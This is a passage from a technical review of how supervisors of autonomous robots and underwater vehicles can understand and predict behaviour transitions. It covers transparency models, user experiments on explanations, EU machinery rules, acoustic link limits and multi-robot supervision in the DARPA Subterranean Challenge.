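1. The first group sees only the vehicle's position on a chart.
2. The second also has a printed list of the behaviours and their run conditions.
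3. The third has the chart, the list and a live display that highlights the active behaviours.
4. The fourth has everything the third has, and a written reason after each transition.
5. The fifth has everything the third has, and a display of how close each inactive behaviour is to taking over.

Comparing the first two groups would show how much knowing the rules helps. Comparing the second and third would show what the live display adds, which the R5 experiments could not separate from the effect of the labels. Comparing the third group with each of the last two would show whether explanations of past transitions, or information about the next one, improved predictions.

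The choice of pauses matters because most of the time nothing changes. Suppose a one-hour mission has ten transitions and the researchers ask a question every 30 seconds. Someone who always answered "the same as now" would be right at least 110 times out of 120, or about 92 per cent, without understanding anything. It would be better to choose 24 pauses, 12 of them shortly before a transition. The score could be the share of transitions predicted correctly minus the share of other pauses at which the participant wrongly predicted a change. Always answering "the same as now" would score 0. A participant who predicted 9 of the 12 transitions and gave 3 false alarms would score 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

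Since some transitions depend on later events, the researchers could estimate the best possible score by restarting the simulation from each pause many times, with different traffic and satellite reception. If the vehicle surfaced within 30 seconds in seven out of ten runs, the best available prediction would be a 70 per cent chance of surfacing, whatever happened in the recording. The researchers could also ask conditional questions, such as what the vehicle would do if another boat came within 90 metres. These would test knowledge of the rules without making participants guess where the boat was going.

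Participants should also say how sure they are of each prediction. The researchers could then check whether a display makes people more accurate or only more confident, as the tutorial did for topics it had not covered. For the last few recordings, they could remove the displays and explanations from every group. People with a good mental model should still predict well, while those who relied on the displays and explanations would probably do worse.

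The experiment would need more people than the R5 tests. If participants' scores had a standard deviation of 0.3, which is only a guess, each group would need about 36 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 between two groups. Five groups would require 180 people, and somewhat more after correcting for multiple comparisons. Experienced supervisors are scarce, so most participants would have to be trained novices, with a smaller group of supervisors to check whether the results were similar.

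The researchers should also ask participants to predict the vehicle's heading, because someone could name the active behaviours correctly and still fail to predict a sharp turn like the one in the invented example of the approaching boat.

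## How much a busy supervisor should be told

The volunteers who watched R5 had only one robot to follow and no other task. A supervisor may have to monitor four vehicles and a radio, and reading about one vehicle takes attention away from the others. A display that helped the volunteers could therefore slow a supervisor down, so designers also have to decide what to leave out.

### Starting from the supervisor's decision

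Most of the displays described so far are designed around the robot's internals. ABOD3 draws drives because R5's planner has drives, and uFunctionVis draws utility functions because the IvP Helm adds them up. Designers could instead start from the decisions a supervisor has to make. When the underwater survey vehicle surfaces for a position fix, the supervisor needs different information for each decision.

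| Decision | Information that would help |
|---|---|
| Whether to send a boat to recover the vehicle | Whether it has a fault, and when it will dive again |
| Whether to warn a nearby ship | Where the vehicle will be for the next ten minutes |
| Whether to change the surfacing interval for the next mission | How long each fix took, and how far the position estimate had drifted |

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) give a similar example in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, where agents are robots or programs that pursue goals with some independence. They suggest that an operator under time pressure may need only the agent's proposed action and its likely outcome, without the reasoning. This is plausible, but nobody had tested it, according to Bhaskara's 2017 review for Australia's defence research agency, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*.

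A weakness of choosing information by task is that designers cannot foresee every decision. A supervisor facing a new kind of fault may need a detail the designer left out. The robot's internals should therefore stay available on request, even if the main screen omits them.

### Three levels of information

Chen and colleagues, most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, proposed the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model to help designers choose. It builds on the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, which has three stages: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. The SAT model sorts information about an agent into three matching levels:

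- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 covers its projections, such as likely consequences and the chance of success, and how uncertain they are.

Endsley's stages build on each other, but Chen and colleagues treat their levels as separate kinds of information, so a display can include levels 1 and 3 without level 2.

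Here is how the levels might look for the survey mission. Suppose the vehicle surfaces only during its transit, starts its clock when the transit begins, and surfaces after every 200 seconds under water. It dives again when it gets a fix, or after 600 seconds at the surface. The other numbers are invented.

| | Surveying | Starting the transit | At the surface for 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | On line 8 of 10 | Heading for the waypoint | Waiting for a position fix |
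| Level 2 | Two lines remain, and surfacing is off until the survey ends | The survey is complete and no fix is due | The clock reached 200 seconds and no fix has arrived |
| Level 3 | Transit should begin in about 6 minutes | First surfacing in 200 seconds, arrival in 19 to 55 minutes | Will dive when a fix arrives, or in 510 seconds at the latest |

The range for the arrival time is wide because the vehicle surfaces for satellite fixes. If the transit takes 15 minutes underwater, the vehicle surfaces four times on the way. If each stop lasts between 1 and 10 minutes and the vehicle makes no headway at the surface, the stops add between 4 and 40 minutes, for a total of 19 to 55 minutes. A display that gave only the midpoint, 37 minutes, would look more precise but could be wrong by 18 minutes in either direction.

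Level 3 is the hardest to fill in for a behaviour-based robot. Software can display the coming steps of an agent that plans its route in advance, but the survey vehicle has no list of steps to display because the order of its modes depends on events that have not happened yet. The control software's records can supply levels 1 and 2, but a separate program has to work out level 3, for example by simulating the mission from its present state. Its prediction could be wrong even when the rest of the display is correct.

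The designer could limit the projection to the next transition and its trigger, as in the last column of the table. A longer projection would soon include too many possible sequences of modes for a supervisor to read at a glance.

### What the model predicts about trust and workload

For Chen and colleagues, the aim of transparency is calibrated trust, which means trust that matches how reliable the agent is. If a display reveals that an agent is unreliable, trust in it should fall. Poorly calibrated trust leads people to accept bad advice or reject good advice. A rise in trust ratings is therefore evidence that a display works only if people also make better decisions.

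Operators' workload is expected to rise because they have more to read. Software could offset some of this by doing calculations for them, such as estimating a plan's chance of success.

### Experiments with several vehicles

IMPACT was a US Department of Defense project in which one operator managed a group of air, ground and surface vehicles. The operator chose "plays", which were templates such as two aircraft searching a route. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes two laboratory experiments that supported the project, both with college students and a simulated planning agent. For each mission, the agent offered two plans and recommended Plan A. The student could accept it or choose Plan B.

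The first experiment, by Mercado and others, compared three levels of transparency. At the lowest level, students saw only the basic plan. The middle level added the agent's reasoning, such as the speed and coverage of each vehicle. The highest also showed projections and uncertainty, using faded icons and notes, for example that fog might affect a vehicle's speed. Bhaskara reports how often students made the right choice.

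| Information shown | Accepted the agent's advice when it was right | Rejected the agent's advice when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Showing students the agent's reasoning made them better at both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. Adding information about the agent's uncertainty hardly changed how often they accepted good advice, but it made them much better at rejecting bad advice. Out of 20 pieces of bad advice, students would wrongly accept about nine when shown only the basic plan, seven when also shown the reasoning, and four when shown everything. Response times and workload ratings did not differ between the conditions. Students trusted the agent's decisions more with the most information than with the least.

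In the second experiment, Stowers and others showed projections and uncertainty separately. Students again performed best with all the information and reported no extra workload, but they took longer to decide. Bhaskara adds that they rated the version with uncertainty least usable, though the paper she reviewed did not show whether the difference was significant.

A few extra seconds per decision could matter to a supervisor with several vehicles. If four vehicles each needed 15 decisions an hour, five extra seconds per decision would take up five minutes of every hour.

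*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a larger experiment with a less reassuring result. Each of 131 students chose vehicles for 200 missions, with 25 seconds per choice. A recommender program gave the right advice 75 per cent of the time. In half the missions, students also saw which vehicle the program rated better on each capability and how it had adjusted the scores for conditions such as rain. With this information, they accepted good advice more often, made correct decisions faster, reported less workload and trusted the program more. However, they were no better at rejecting bad advice.

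Researchers often separate two measures in such experiments. Let *H* be the share of good advice that people accept and *F* the share of bad advice that they accept. The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Then

- sensitivity, the ability to tell good advice from bad, is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*);
- bias is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], and a lower value means a stronger tendency to agree.

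Suppose *H* rises from 0.8 to 0.9 while *F* stays at 0.3. Sensitivity rises from 1.37 to 1.81, and *c* falls from −0.16 to −0.38. By these measures, people are better judges but also more inclined to agree. The 2024 experiment found the same pattern, and its report cites several earlier vehicle experiments that also found more agreement. The report suggests that people do not always study the extra information closely enough to check the advice.

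About half the students also saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant 90 or 60 per cent. The labels had no overall benefit. When the program was only "somewhat" confident, students rejected more bad advice but also more good advice. The labels changed how willing students were to agree with the program but did not help them tell which advice was wrong.

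At level 3 of the SAT model, a display reading "70 per cent chance of a fix within two minutes" might make a supervisor more cautious, but it would not help them work out whether the receiver had failed. Showing how long recent fixes took would be more useful, because the supervisor could compare those times with the present delay.

### What wider reviews found

Bhaskara compared five studies, including early reports of the IMPACT experiments. She concluded that showing people an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but that adding more information did not reliably improve it further and sometimes made it worse. None of the five studies tested whether people's mental models had improved, although the case for transparency depends on that improvement.

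*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a later and broader review, screened more than 1,500 papers and kept 17. In six studies people judged an agent's proposals, in five they supervised an agent and could take over, and in six they only watched. The reviewers found promising effects on situation awareness and performance, without extra workload, for people who judged proposals or supervised. Their conclusion does not extend to people who only watched, as a supervisor does for much of an uneventful mission.

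Only two of the 17 studies found that workload increased, which counts against Chen and colleagues' expectation. But some samples were as small as ten people, and a small study can easily miss a moderate effect. Twelve of the studies used people with no expertise in the task. Four used experts, but in two of those the experts were car drivers, so the review contains little evidence about professional supervisors. Bhaskara had also asked for experiments on whether time pressure or extra work would cancel the benefits.

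Maritime research has begun to fill the gap. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 nautical navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's doctoral dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency in this setting affected situation awareness and task performance but not workload. The navigators' task was closer to overseeing marine vehicles than a student's choice between two plans is, although they interpreted information and did not run a fleet.

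### When more detail makes things worse

In another series of experiments, participants guided a convoy of vehicles with help from RoboLeader, an agent that proposed route changes. One group saw only the proposal. A second group also saw the reason for it, such as dense fog ahead, and a third saw the reason and how old the report behind it was (one hour, for example).

When participants knew little about the alternative route, seeing the reason for a proposal made them less likely to accept a bad one. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, those who also saw the report's age did about as badly as those who saw no reason at all. An hour-old report of fog is hard to interpret, since the fog might have cleared or got worse.

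The group that performed best also reported the least trust in RoboLeader, so choosing the version that people trusted most would have meant choosing one with which they performed worse.

In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and RoboLeader's reasons did not clearly help them. The reasons seemed to harm people who had said they were likely to rely on automation without checking it. How much an explanation helps may therefore depend on what the supervisor already knows.

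A survey vehicle's display could confuse people in the same way as the hour-old fog report. "Last fix 9 minutes old" is accurate, but many people would not know whether to worry. "Position may be wrong by up to 50 metres" would be easier to interpret because it gives the consequence.

Detail can also distract experts. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear control room operators. Showing information about individual automated components next to those components on the screen helped operators respond faster and notice more faults. In the third experiment, separate screens showed the activities of an agent that ran the whole plant. Operators with these screens noticed fewer faults and did fewer checks, perhaps because watching the agent left them less time to watch the plant.

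### A full explanation or none

In *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, Winikoff (2026) tested whether people benefit from an explanation at all. His software explains the actions of belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which choose among explicit plans. A full explanation lists every goal, belief and preference that led to an action. A contrastive explanation covers only why the agent did one thing rather than another, leaving out whatever both options have in common.

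In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague was out of her office and that the agent preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If someone asks why the agent did not borrow a colleague's card, it is enough to say that its own card was available and that it preferred to use its own. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated plans, the typical contrastive explanation, which covers only why the agent did one thing rather than another, stayed about the same length as full explanations grew beyond ten parts.

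Winikoff then analysed questionnaires from 104 people, who read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive ones and a third received none. After each scenario, all participants said whether they believed the system had done the right thing.

In two of the six scenarios, people with a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people with no explanation. The other four scenarios showed no significant difference. Median trust was also lower with full explanations than with none (3.17 against 3.33 out of 5 for the robot, and 3 against 3.5 for the drone), but not significantly. The paper's discussion nevertheless describes full explanations as having reduced trust, which is a stronger claim than the results support.

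The drop in confidence is also less certain than it first appears. The two *p* values were 0.010 and 0.012 after a correction for comparing several groups. A strict correction for also testing six scenarios would multiply them by six, to 0.060 and 0.072, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The result is a good reason to test explanations before using them, but weak evidence that explanations generally do harm.

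The comparison between the two kinds of explanation was clearer. People trusted both systems significantly more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. But they preferred contrastive explanations in two scenarios and full ones in two others, even though full explanations had lowered confidence in the latter two. Asking supervisors which explanation they prefer would therefore be a poor way to choose one.

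A contrastive explanation also has to address the alternative the person had in mind. One of the pancake scenarios explained why the robot had used a spatula instead of throwing the pancake in the air. Winikoff suspects that few readers had expected it to throw the pancake, and the explanation didn't mention that the pancake was ready to turn. Similarly, an explanation of why the survey vehicle surfaced "instead of continuing its transit" would not help a supervisor who had expected it to come home. Letting the supervisor name the alternative would avoid this problem but would add a step.

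### Before or after a failure

In *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024), a robot collected a screw for a gearbox kit while an experimenter interfered, for example by moving the screw bin. The researchers added nodes called assumption checkers to the behaviour tree that controlled the robot. These nodes monitored conditions the task depended on, such as whether the caddy that held the parts was within reach, so the robot could give an explanation before it attempted an action that was likely to fail.

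Each of 186 online participants watched three videos, one with each kind of message:

- The basic message stated only that the robot could not complete its task.
- The reactive message came after the failure and named the step that had failed, for example that the robot could not pick up the screw because it could not detect one.
- The proactive message came before the failure and gave the cause, for example that the bin was empty.

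Participants then picked the cause of the failure from a list. These are the shares who picked the right one.

| What had gone wrong | Basic | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screw bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Someone had moved the screw bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| The caddy was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

The proactive messages also received higher ratings for trust and timing, and 127 people preferred them. But they differed from the other messages in both timing and content, so the experiment cannot show how much the early warning helped. The timing ratings suggest that content matters, because people rated the timing of the reactive messages as more appropriate than that of the basic ones, although both came at the same point. A fairer test would add one message that gives the cause after the failure and another that warns of trouble in advance without giving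 the cause.

The reactive message could also mislead people. When the bin was empty, 52 per cent of those who received this message thought there were screws in it that the robot could not see, compared with 5 per cent of those who received the basic message. The reactive message was true, since the robot had failed to detect a screw, but it led many people to suspect the camera when they needed to refill the bin.

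An early warning is useful to a busy supervisor only if they can act on it. LeMasurier and colleagues quote a participant who thought it reasonable for the robot to try to solve the problem before reporting it. Suppose the survey vehicle has waited 300 of its 600 seconds for a fix. A warning at this point would help a supervisor who could send it a position from the ship, but it would be another interruption for one who could only wait. Most such delays would probably end by themselves.

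### From recommended plans to transitions

Most of these experiments did not involve behaviour-based robots. The IMPACT agent, RoboLeader and the recommender in the 2024 experiment proposed plans and waited for a decision. Winikoff's agents also follow explicit plans. LeMasurier and colleagues used a behaviour tree, but their participants watched one robot and had no other work.

The closest case among the SAT experiments is a simulated robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. It weighs competing motivators, such as saving time and saving resources, and picks one action. In an experiment by Selkowitz and others, people watched for threats while following the robot on a display. They predicted the robot's future state better when the display included its projections, and they did not report a higher workload. Adding information about uncertainty did not improve their predictions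 further. Part of the gain may have come from reading the projection off the screen, so the result does not show that people could have predicted the robot's behaviour without it.

The findings on accepting and rejecting plans apply most directly to approval points, where a vehicle waits for permission before it changes behaviour. The evidence favours giving the supervisor the reason for the request and any specific doubts about it at these points.

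These findings apply less well to transitions that the vehicle makes by itself, because the supervisor accepts those by doing nothing and must intervene to reject them. Faults are also likely to be much rarer than bad advice was in the experiments. If 10 out of 1,000 transitions were faulty, and supervisors performed as well as the students with the most information in the first IMPACT experiment, they would stop 8 of the 10 faulty transitions but also interrupt about 109 that were working properly. In practice they would probably learn to intervene less and then miss more faults. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe a related problem, the automation conundrum, in which supervisors become less likely to notice when something goes wrong as a system becomes more reliable.

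### What European law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It covers autonomous mobile machinery, such as driverless warehouse trucks and farm vehicles. It excludes seagoing vessels, so it would probably not cover the underwater survey vehicle.

Where such a machine needs a supervisory function, the Regulation requires the supervisor to receive, remotely, a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning in its working area. The information must also alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require intervention. The machine must not operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

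In terms of the SAT model, these rules require level 1 and a small part of level 3, the warning of impending danger. They do not cover the machine's reasoning. A separate provision on ergonomics calls for machines to communicate to operators, in a comprehensible way, what they are going to do and why, but it concerns machines with self-evolving behaviour, which suggests systems that continue to learn. A robot whose engineers wrote all its behaviours by hand might fall outside it, however hard its transitions are to predict. Its manufacturer could then probably satisfy the rules on supervision without displaying the reason for a transition.

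## Supervision over weak and delayed links

Driverless warehouse trucks usually have a link that can carry a complete view of the machine to a remote supervisor. Submerged vehicles lack one because seawater absorbs radio signals, so their modems have to send data as sound. Researchers have tested most of the displays and explanations described so far over WiFi, on video or in simulation. The supervisor of a submerged vehicle may receive only a few bytes about a transition, and may receive them after the next one.

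### What the links can carry

In 2010, Benjamin and colleagues reported that the acoustic link between underwater vehicles could carry about 100 bytes a minute, compared with 100 megabytes a second between systems on board a single vehicle. Information took 10 to 30 minutes to travel to or from the operators, so they could adjust a mission at most once an hour.

Suppose a vehicle on the Bravo mission sent its mode to the supervisor four times a second, as often as the helm may run. The text "Active:Returning" takes up 16 bytes, so the vehicle would send 16 × 4 × 60 = 3,840 bytes a minute, about 38 times what the 2010 link could carry.

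Recent equipment is faster, but speeds vary widely. *An Asynchronous Triggered MAC Protocol for Underwater Acoustic Networks* (2026) describes modems, used in lake and coastal trials, that send 1,000 bits a second over up to 5.5 kilometres. The modems in *Is DRL-based MAC Ready for Underwater Acoustic Networks?* (2026) send 100 bits a second. *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research* (2025) gives a limit of 30 bytes every four seconds, or 60 bits a second.

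| Link | Bytes a minute | Mode text as a multiple of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles, 2010 | 100 | 38 |
| Low-cost fleet | 450 | 8.5 |
| 100 bits a second, without pauses | 750 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 bits a second, without pauses | 7,500 | 0.5 |

Each packet on the fastest link starts with a 0.3-second preamble. Although the link seems to have room for the mode text, the preambles alone would take 72 seconds if the vehicle sent 240 separate packets a minute. The 100-bit modem needs about five seconds between transmissions, so it could send only about 11 five-byte messages a minute.

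Sound travels about 1.5 kilometres a second in seawater, so it would cover 5.5 kilometres in under four seconds. Most of the 10 to 30 minute delay must therefore have other causes, such as waiting for a turn to transmit or for another vehicle to relay the message. An operator on a ship near the vehicle could receive a message much sooner.

Capacity also varies with water conditions. Schneider and Schmidt (2010), in *Unified Command and Control for Heterogeneous Marine Sensing Networks*, report rates between 20 and 2,000 bits a second in good conditions. In water about 20 metres deep, communication sometimes failed for tens of minutes. They found reliability much more important than speed. A supervisor can plan around a slow link more easily than around one that fails without warning.

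### A transition in five bytes

The vehicle could send its mode only when the mode changes, as a number instead of text. With five-byte messages, the 2010 link could carry 20 mode changes a minute if it carried nothing else.

Schneider and Schmidt developed the Dynamic Compact Control Language, a set of rules for packing messages this tightly. A field with *N* named values takes log₂(*N* + 1) bits, and a whole number from *a* to *b* takes log₂(*b* − *a* + 2) bits, both rounded up. Each formula includes one extra value to mark missing data. The invented transition message below follows these rules, with one byte added to identify the message type.

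| Field | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Message type | One byte | 8 |
| Vehicle | 7 vehicles | 3 |
| Mode left | 15 modes | 4 |
| Mode entered | 15 modes | 4 |
| Cause | 31 causes | 5 |
| Seconds since the hour | 0 to 4,094 | 12 |
| Message number | 0 to 14, then repeating | 4 |
| Total | | 40 |

A program on the ship could use these 40 bits to fill in a stored template and display "Vehicle 3 changed from Transit to Surface at 14:02 because a position fix was due." Sending the sentence from the vehicle as text would take up most of a minute's capacity.

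The message is too short to include the measurements behind the cause, such as the distance to another boat. It also omits the behaviours' scores and weights, the earlier steps in a chain of flags, and what the vehicle would have done otherwise. A supervisor can find fixed settings, such as the 200-second surfacing interval, in the mission file, but not weights that change during the mission. The hypothetical 60-degree turn to avoid a boat would produce no message, because the mode stays the same. To get one, the planner would have to add another trigger, such as any change of more than 45 degrees in the commanded heading.

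Numbered modes also require both ends to have the same list. Schneider and Schmidt's messages do not describe their own contents, so the sender and receiver need identical definitions. If a planner added a mode to the vehicle's list but not the ship's, the display could show the wrong mode with no sign of an error.

If no message arrives, the vehicle may have stayed in the same mode, or the message may have been lost. The message numbers would reveal a gap, but only once a later message arrived. Regular status messages would help sooner, but they also use capacity. Schneider and Schmidt's status message is 26 bytes, so sending one a minute would leave room for 14 transition messages on the 2010 link. Four vehicles sharing that link would need 104 bytes a minute for status alone. If each sent its status every two minutes instead, together they could report nine transitions a minute.

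Messages also have to queue before they are sent. In Schneider and Schmidt's system, each type of message has its own queue, and the vehicle sends from the queue with the highest priority, *P* = *V*(*t* − *τ*)/*T*, where *V* is the importance of that type, *t* is the current time, *τ* is when the vehicle last sent a message of that type, and *T* is how long such messages stay useful. The rule prevents a stream of urgent sonar reports from blocking status messages forever.

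The rule can delay news of a transition that closely follows another. Suppose the vehicle can send one message every 15 seconds and always has a sonar report waiting, with *V* = 4 and *T* = 60 seconds. Transition messages have *V* = 1 and the same *T*. A transition after ten quiet minutes has a priority of 10 and goes first. If another transition follows within 15 seconds, its message starts with a priority of only 0.25 and has to wait until at least a minute after the first. If the vehicle surfaced and quickly dived again, the supervisor would learn promptly about the surfacing but late about the dive.

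### Which proposals still work

The proposals in earlier sections need very different amounts of communication.

| Proposal | What has to cross the link | Use over the 2010 link |
|---|---|---|
| Declared modes, state machine or behaviour tree | A code for the current mode or node | Works if both ends have the same copy |
| Checks before launch, hysteresis | Nothing | Works |
| Approval point | A request and a reply | Works if the vehicle can wait 20 to 60 minutes |
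| Live display of every planner event | Up to thousands of events a minute | Does not work |
| Written reason for a transition | A cause code | Works for causes that have a code |
| Follow-up questions about earlier decisions | Much of the vehicle's log | Usually has to wait until recovery |

The vehicle could run a surrogate model like the one in the river trial and send the model's output as a code, though the code would be no more accurate than the model.

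Forecasts can be more useful than reports when messages arrive late. "At the surface now" may be false by the time the supervisor reads it, but "next surfacing due at 14:20" is still useful ten minutes after the vehicle sends it. When a clock triggers the transition, the vehicle can send such a forecast, a level 3 projection in the SAT model, in a few bytes, but it cannot give a time for a turn that depends on another boat.

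### One operator, several marine vehicles

Schneider and Schmidt developed their system, Unified C2 (command and control), in six field trials in 2008 and 2009. One operator could command several underwater and surface vehicles of different makes, all running MOOS-IvP. In the 2009 trial off Panama City, Florida, two underwater vehicles worked together to detect objects like mines on the seabed.

The operator saw the vehicles' positions and tracks on Google Earth and could replay them faster than real time. The ship's bridge could have the same display. Each status message sent to the ship included the state of the vehicle's autonomy software, but Schneider and Schmidt list only positions, speeds, headings and depths among the vehicle data on the display, so the operator may not have seen that state on the main screen.

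To intervene, the operator filled in a form on a computer. The ship then sent a command of up to 32 bytes, which could change a submerged vehicle's mission, and displayed an acknowledgement when the vehicle received it. Schneider and Schmidt do not count these interventions or report any confusion over transitions.

One screenshot shows two robotic kayaks with instructions to follow an underwater vehicle at 100 metres and relay its messages. Both are off to one side of their assigned positions because they were also avoiding the research ship. The caption explains this, but an operator looking only at the map might have suspected a steering fault.

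When the two vehicles needed to exchange more information during the Florida trial, the researchers added fields to the status message by editing a few lines of a text file. They could have added a code giving the reason in the same way.

### Two autonomy systems on one boat

In *Coordinating Multiple Autonomies to Improve Mission Performance*, Cesar, DeFilippo and colleagues combined MOOS-IvP with Neptune, SeeByte's mission-planning software. They tested the combined system on the Charles River in July 2021 with RoboWhaler, a vessel built on Philos, which had been the lookout in the surrogate model's river trial. RoboWhaler crossed the river with buoys, a small boat driven by an engineer and some passing kayaks in its way.

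Neptune plans a route and sends waypoints to the IvP Helm, which steers the vessel. When sensors detect an obstacle, Neptune sends a new route only if the old one has become impossible or the new one differs by more than a set amount, which avoids constant small changes. The helm's avoidance behaviour takes over if Neptune has no information about the obstacle, the route change is too small, or there is no time to replan. In a third arrangement, called pass-through, Neptune commands the heading and speed directly, and the helm's behaviours are off.

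A turn around a kayak could come from a new Neptune route, the helm's avoidance behaviour or a direct Neptune command. The operator's screen showed the vessel, the obstacles and a text report with the last five messages between the two systems and each system's most recent events. The report would help an engineer who read it at the right moment, but five messages could scroll past quickly if several obstacles appeared at once.

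Cesar and colleagues do not report any operator interventions during the crossings or any confusion about which system was in control. They used a surface vessel in a river to test whether the two systems could work together, so the tests provide little evidence about supervision over an acoustic link.

### Recent sea trials

*Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research* describes a fleet that an operator supervises through small acoustic messages. One vehicle polls each of the others for its status in turn, and each reply has 28 bytes containing the position, orientation, depth and a set of status bits. The operator follows the vehicles on a screen and can send a command to abort. Planned commands for surfacing, loitering and following waypoints would give the operator more options but also more modes to keep track of.

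In November 2025, researchers tested two cooperating underwater vehicles off La Spezia, Italy. *Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2026) reports that one vehicle sent 100 packets of 64 bytes in about eight and a half minutes, while an operator on a ship listened through a buoy. After waiting longer than the expected transmission time, the operator sent a message that started the next phase, in which the vehicles adjusted their depth to improve communication. The vehicles were waiting for this command, so the operator knew when the transition was due.

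Commands can be very short. *NemeSys* (2025) encodes a new search pattern in 52 bits, with four bits for the pattern and up to six eight-bit settings. Its link is short-range and non-acoustic, but a message of this size would also fit on the acoustic links above.

### One supervisor underground

The Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, tested supervision over intermittent radio links. Robots searched tunnels, underground buildings and caves for objects such as backpacks and phones. Only one person per team could command them, and only while a link existed. *NeBula* (Agha, Otsu and colleagues, 2021) describes the software of Team CoSTAR. The team, led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, came second in the tunnel event in 2019 and won the urban event in 2020.

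NeBula's designers wanted one supervisor to oversee more than five robots. The team sent three or four into each tunnel run and four into each urban run, and usually planned for four to six in the 2021 final. The robots dropped radio relays but soon travelled out of range. *An Addendum to NeBula* (Agha, Otsu and colleagues, 2025) describes a behaviour that takes a robot back into range to exchange data. A supervisor could then learn of many transitions between behaviours at once, long after they happened, so a timeline would be more useful than a display that highlights one behaviour.

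When a link existed, the supervisor could open a diagram of a robot's mission that highlighted the active behaviour. The diagram could show, for example, that a robot had stopped exploring in order to drop a relay. In four runs through a lava tube in California, the operator only started the mission, and the robot explored an average of 400 metres without help.

Supervisors struggled more with workload than with distance. Even near the entrance, where the link was good, one person could not keep up with a large team of robots. CoSTAR therefore developed Copilot, an assistant that schedules tasks, carries out some of them and prompts the supervisor to do the rest. Agha and colleagues report that before Copilot, having to remember tasks overwhelmed supervisors and left them little attention for strategy.

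*Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) describes the version for the final. In the urban event, the supervisor had relied on the mission diagram. The new screen gave priority to a coloured label and a short description of each robot's state, selected from more than 30 sensor readings and statuses. The label flashed red if a robot had fallen over, needed help or had a low battery. In one preliminary run, the team sent in six robots in five and a half minutes, less than the average time for one robot in the urban event.

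In the last run, the supervisor also opened an older program that showed each robot's risk estimates for the ground around it. The new screen left these out, although Kaufmann and colleagues consider them valuable when something unexpected happens. Hiding the robots' reasoning saved the supervisor's attention during normal operation but required a second program when things went wrong.

Kaufmann and colleagues analysed screen recordings, mouse positions and the time spent in each program. They did not measure whether the supervisor misunderstood any transitions, and they left a structured study of workload for later. They found that the team prepared its robots faster, which could have happened without any improvement in the supervisor's mental model.

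*Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) gives a clearer record of another team's interventions. During the 60-minute final, the supervisor steered robots by remote control only at four launches and in five interventions. The only other commands were to drop two relays and, on three occasions, to send a robot home while the supervisor was also steering it through fog. The team considered these few interventions crucial. At other times, the supervisor watched live video from two robots and reviewed reports of objects, which would be impossible over an acoustic link.

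### Transparency before and after the mission

The link is weakest while the vehicle is working. Before launch and after recovery, the crew can connect to the vehicle by WiFi or cable. Designers could therefore provide most of the transparency then, through training, rehearsal in simulation and debriefing. This would still count as transparency under the IEEE definition.

In training, supervisors would learn the modes, time limits and likely transitions of their upcoming mission. They would then rehearse it in simulation, with problems such as a missing satellite signal or an approaching boat. The simulation should show only what the real link would deliver, with the same delays and gaps. The trainer could pause it and ask what the vehicle would do next, then show the full display so that supervisors could check their answers.

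A full log is far too large to send during a mission, so the supervisor would review it afterwards alongside the messages that had arrived at the time. If the helm recorded 200 bytes on each cycle, four times a second, an hour would produce 2.88 megabytes. Sending this at 100 bytes a minute would take 20 days, but copying it over WiFi after the mission would normally take seconds.

The evidence for this approach is indirect. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) reports that operator errors caused a significant fraction of the team's mistakes in the first two events. The team blamed pressure, the use of several computers, and too little practice in unknown environments. Before the final, the team moved all the controls to one computer, so its later win does not show how much practice alone would have helped.

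Debriefing may be necessary because, in the hospital study, experience made staff more confident without correcting their guesses. A supervisor who wrongly assumes that a dive always follows a successful fix could find the mistake in the log, but only in time for the next mission.

### Deciding whether to abort

Training cannot give the supervisor the current facts needed to decide whether to abort. Suppose the survey vehicle surfaces at 14:00 and the delay is 10 to 30 minutes in each direction.

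| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The vehicle surfaces and sends a report |
| By 14:10 | If it is working properly, it dives again |
| 14:10 to 14:30 | The report reaches the supervisor |
| 14:20 to 15:00 | An immediate abort command reaches the vehicle |

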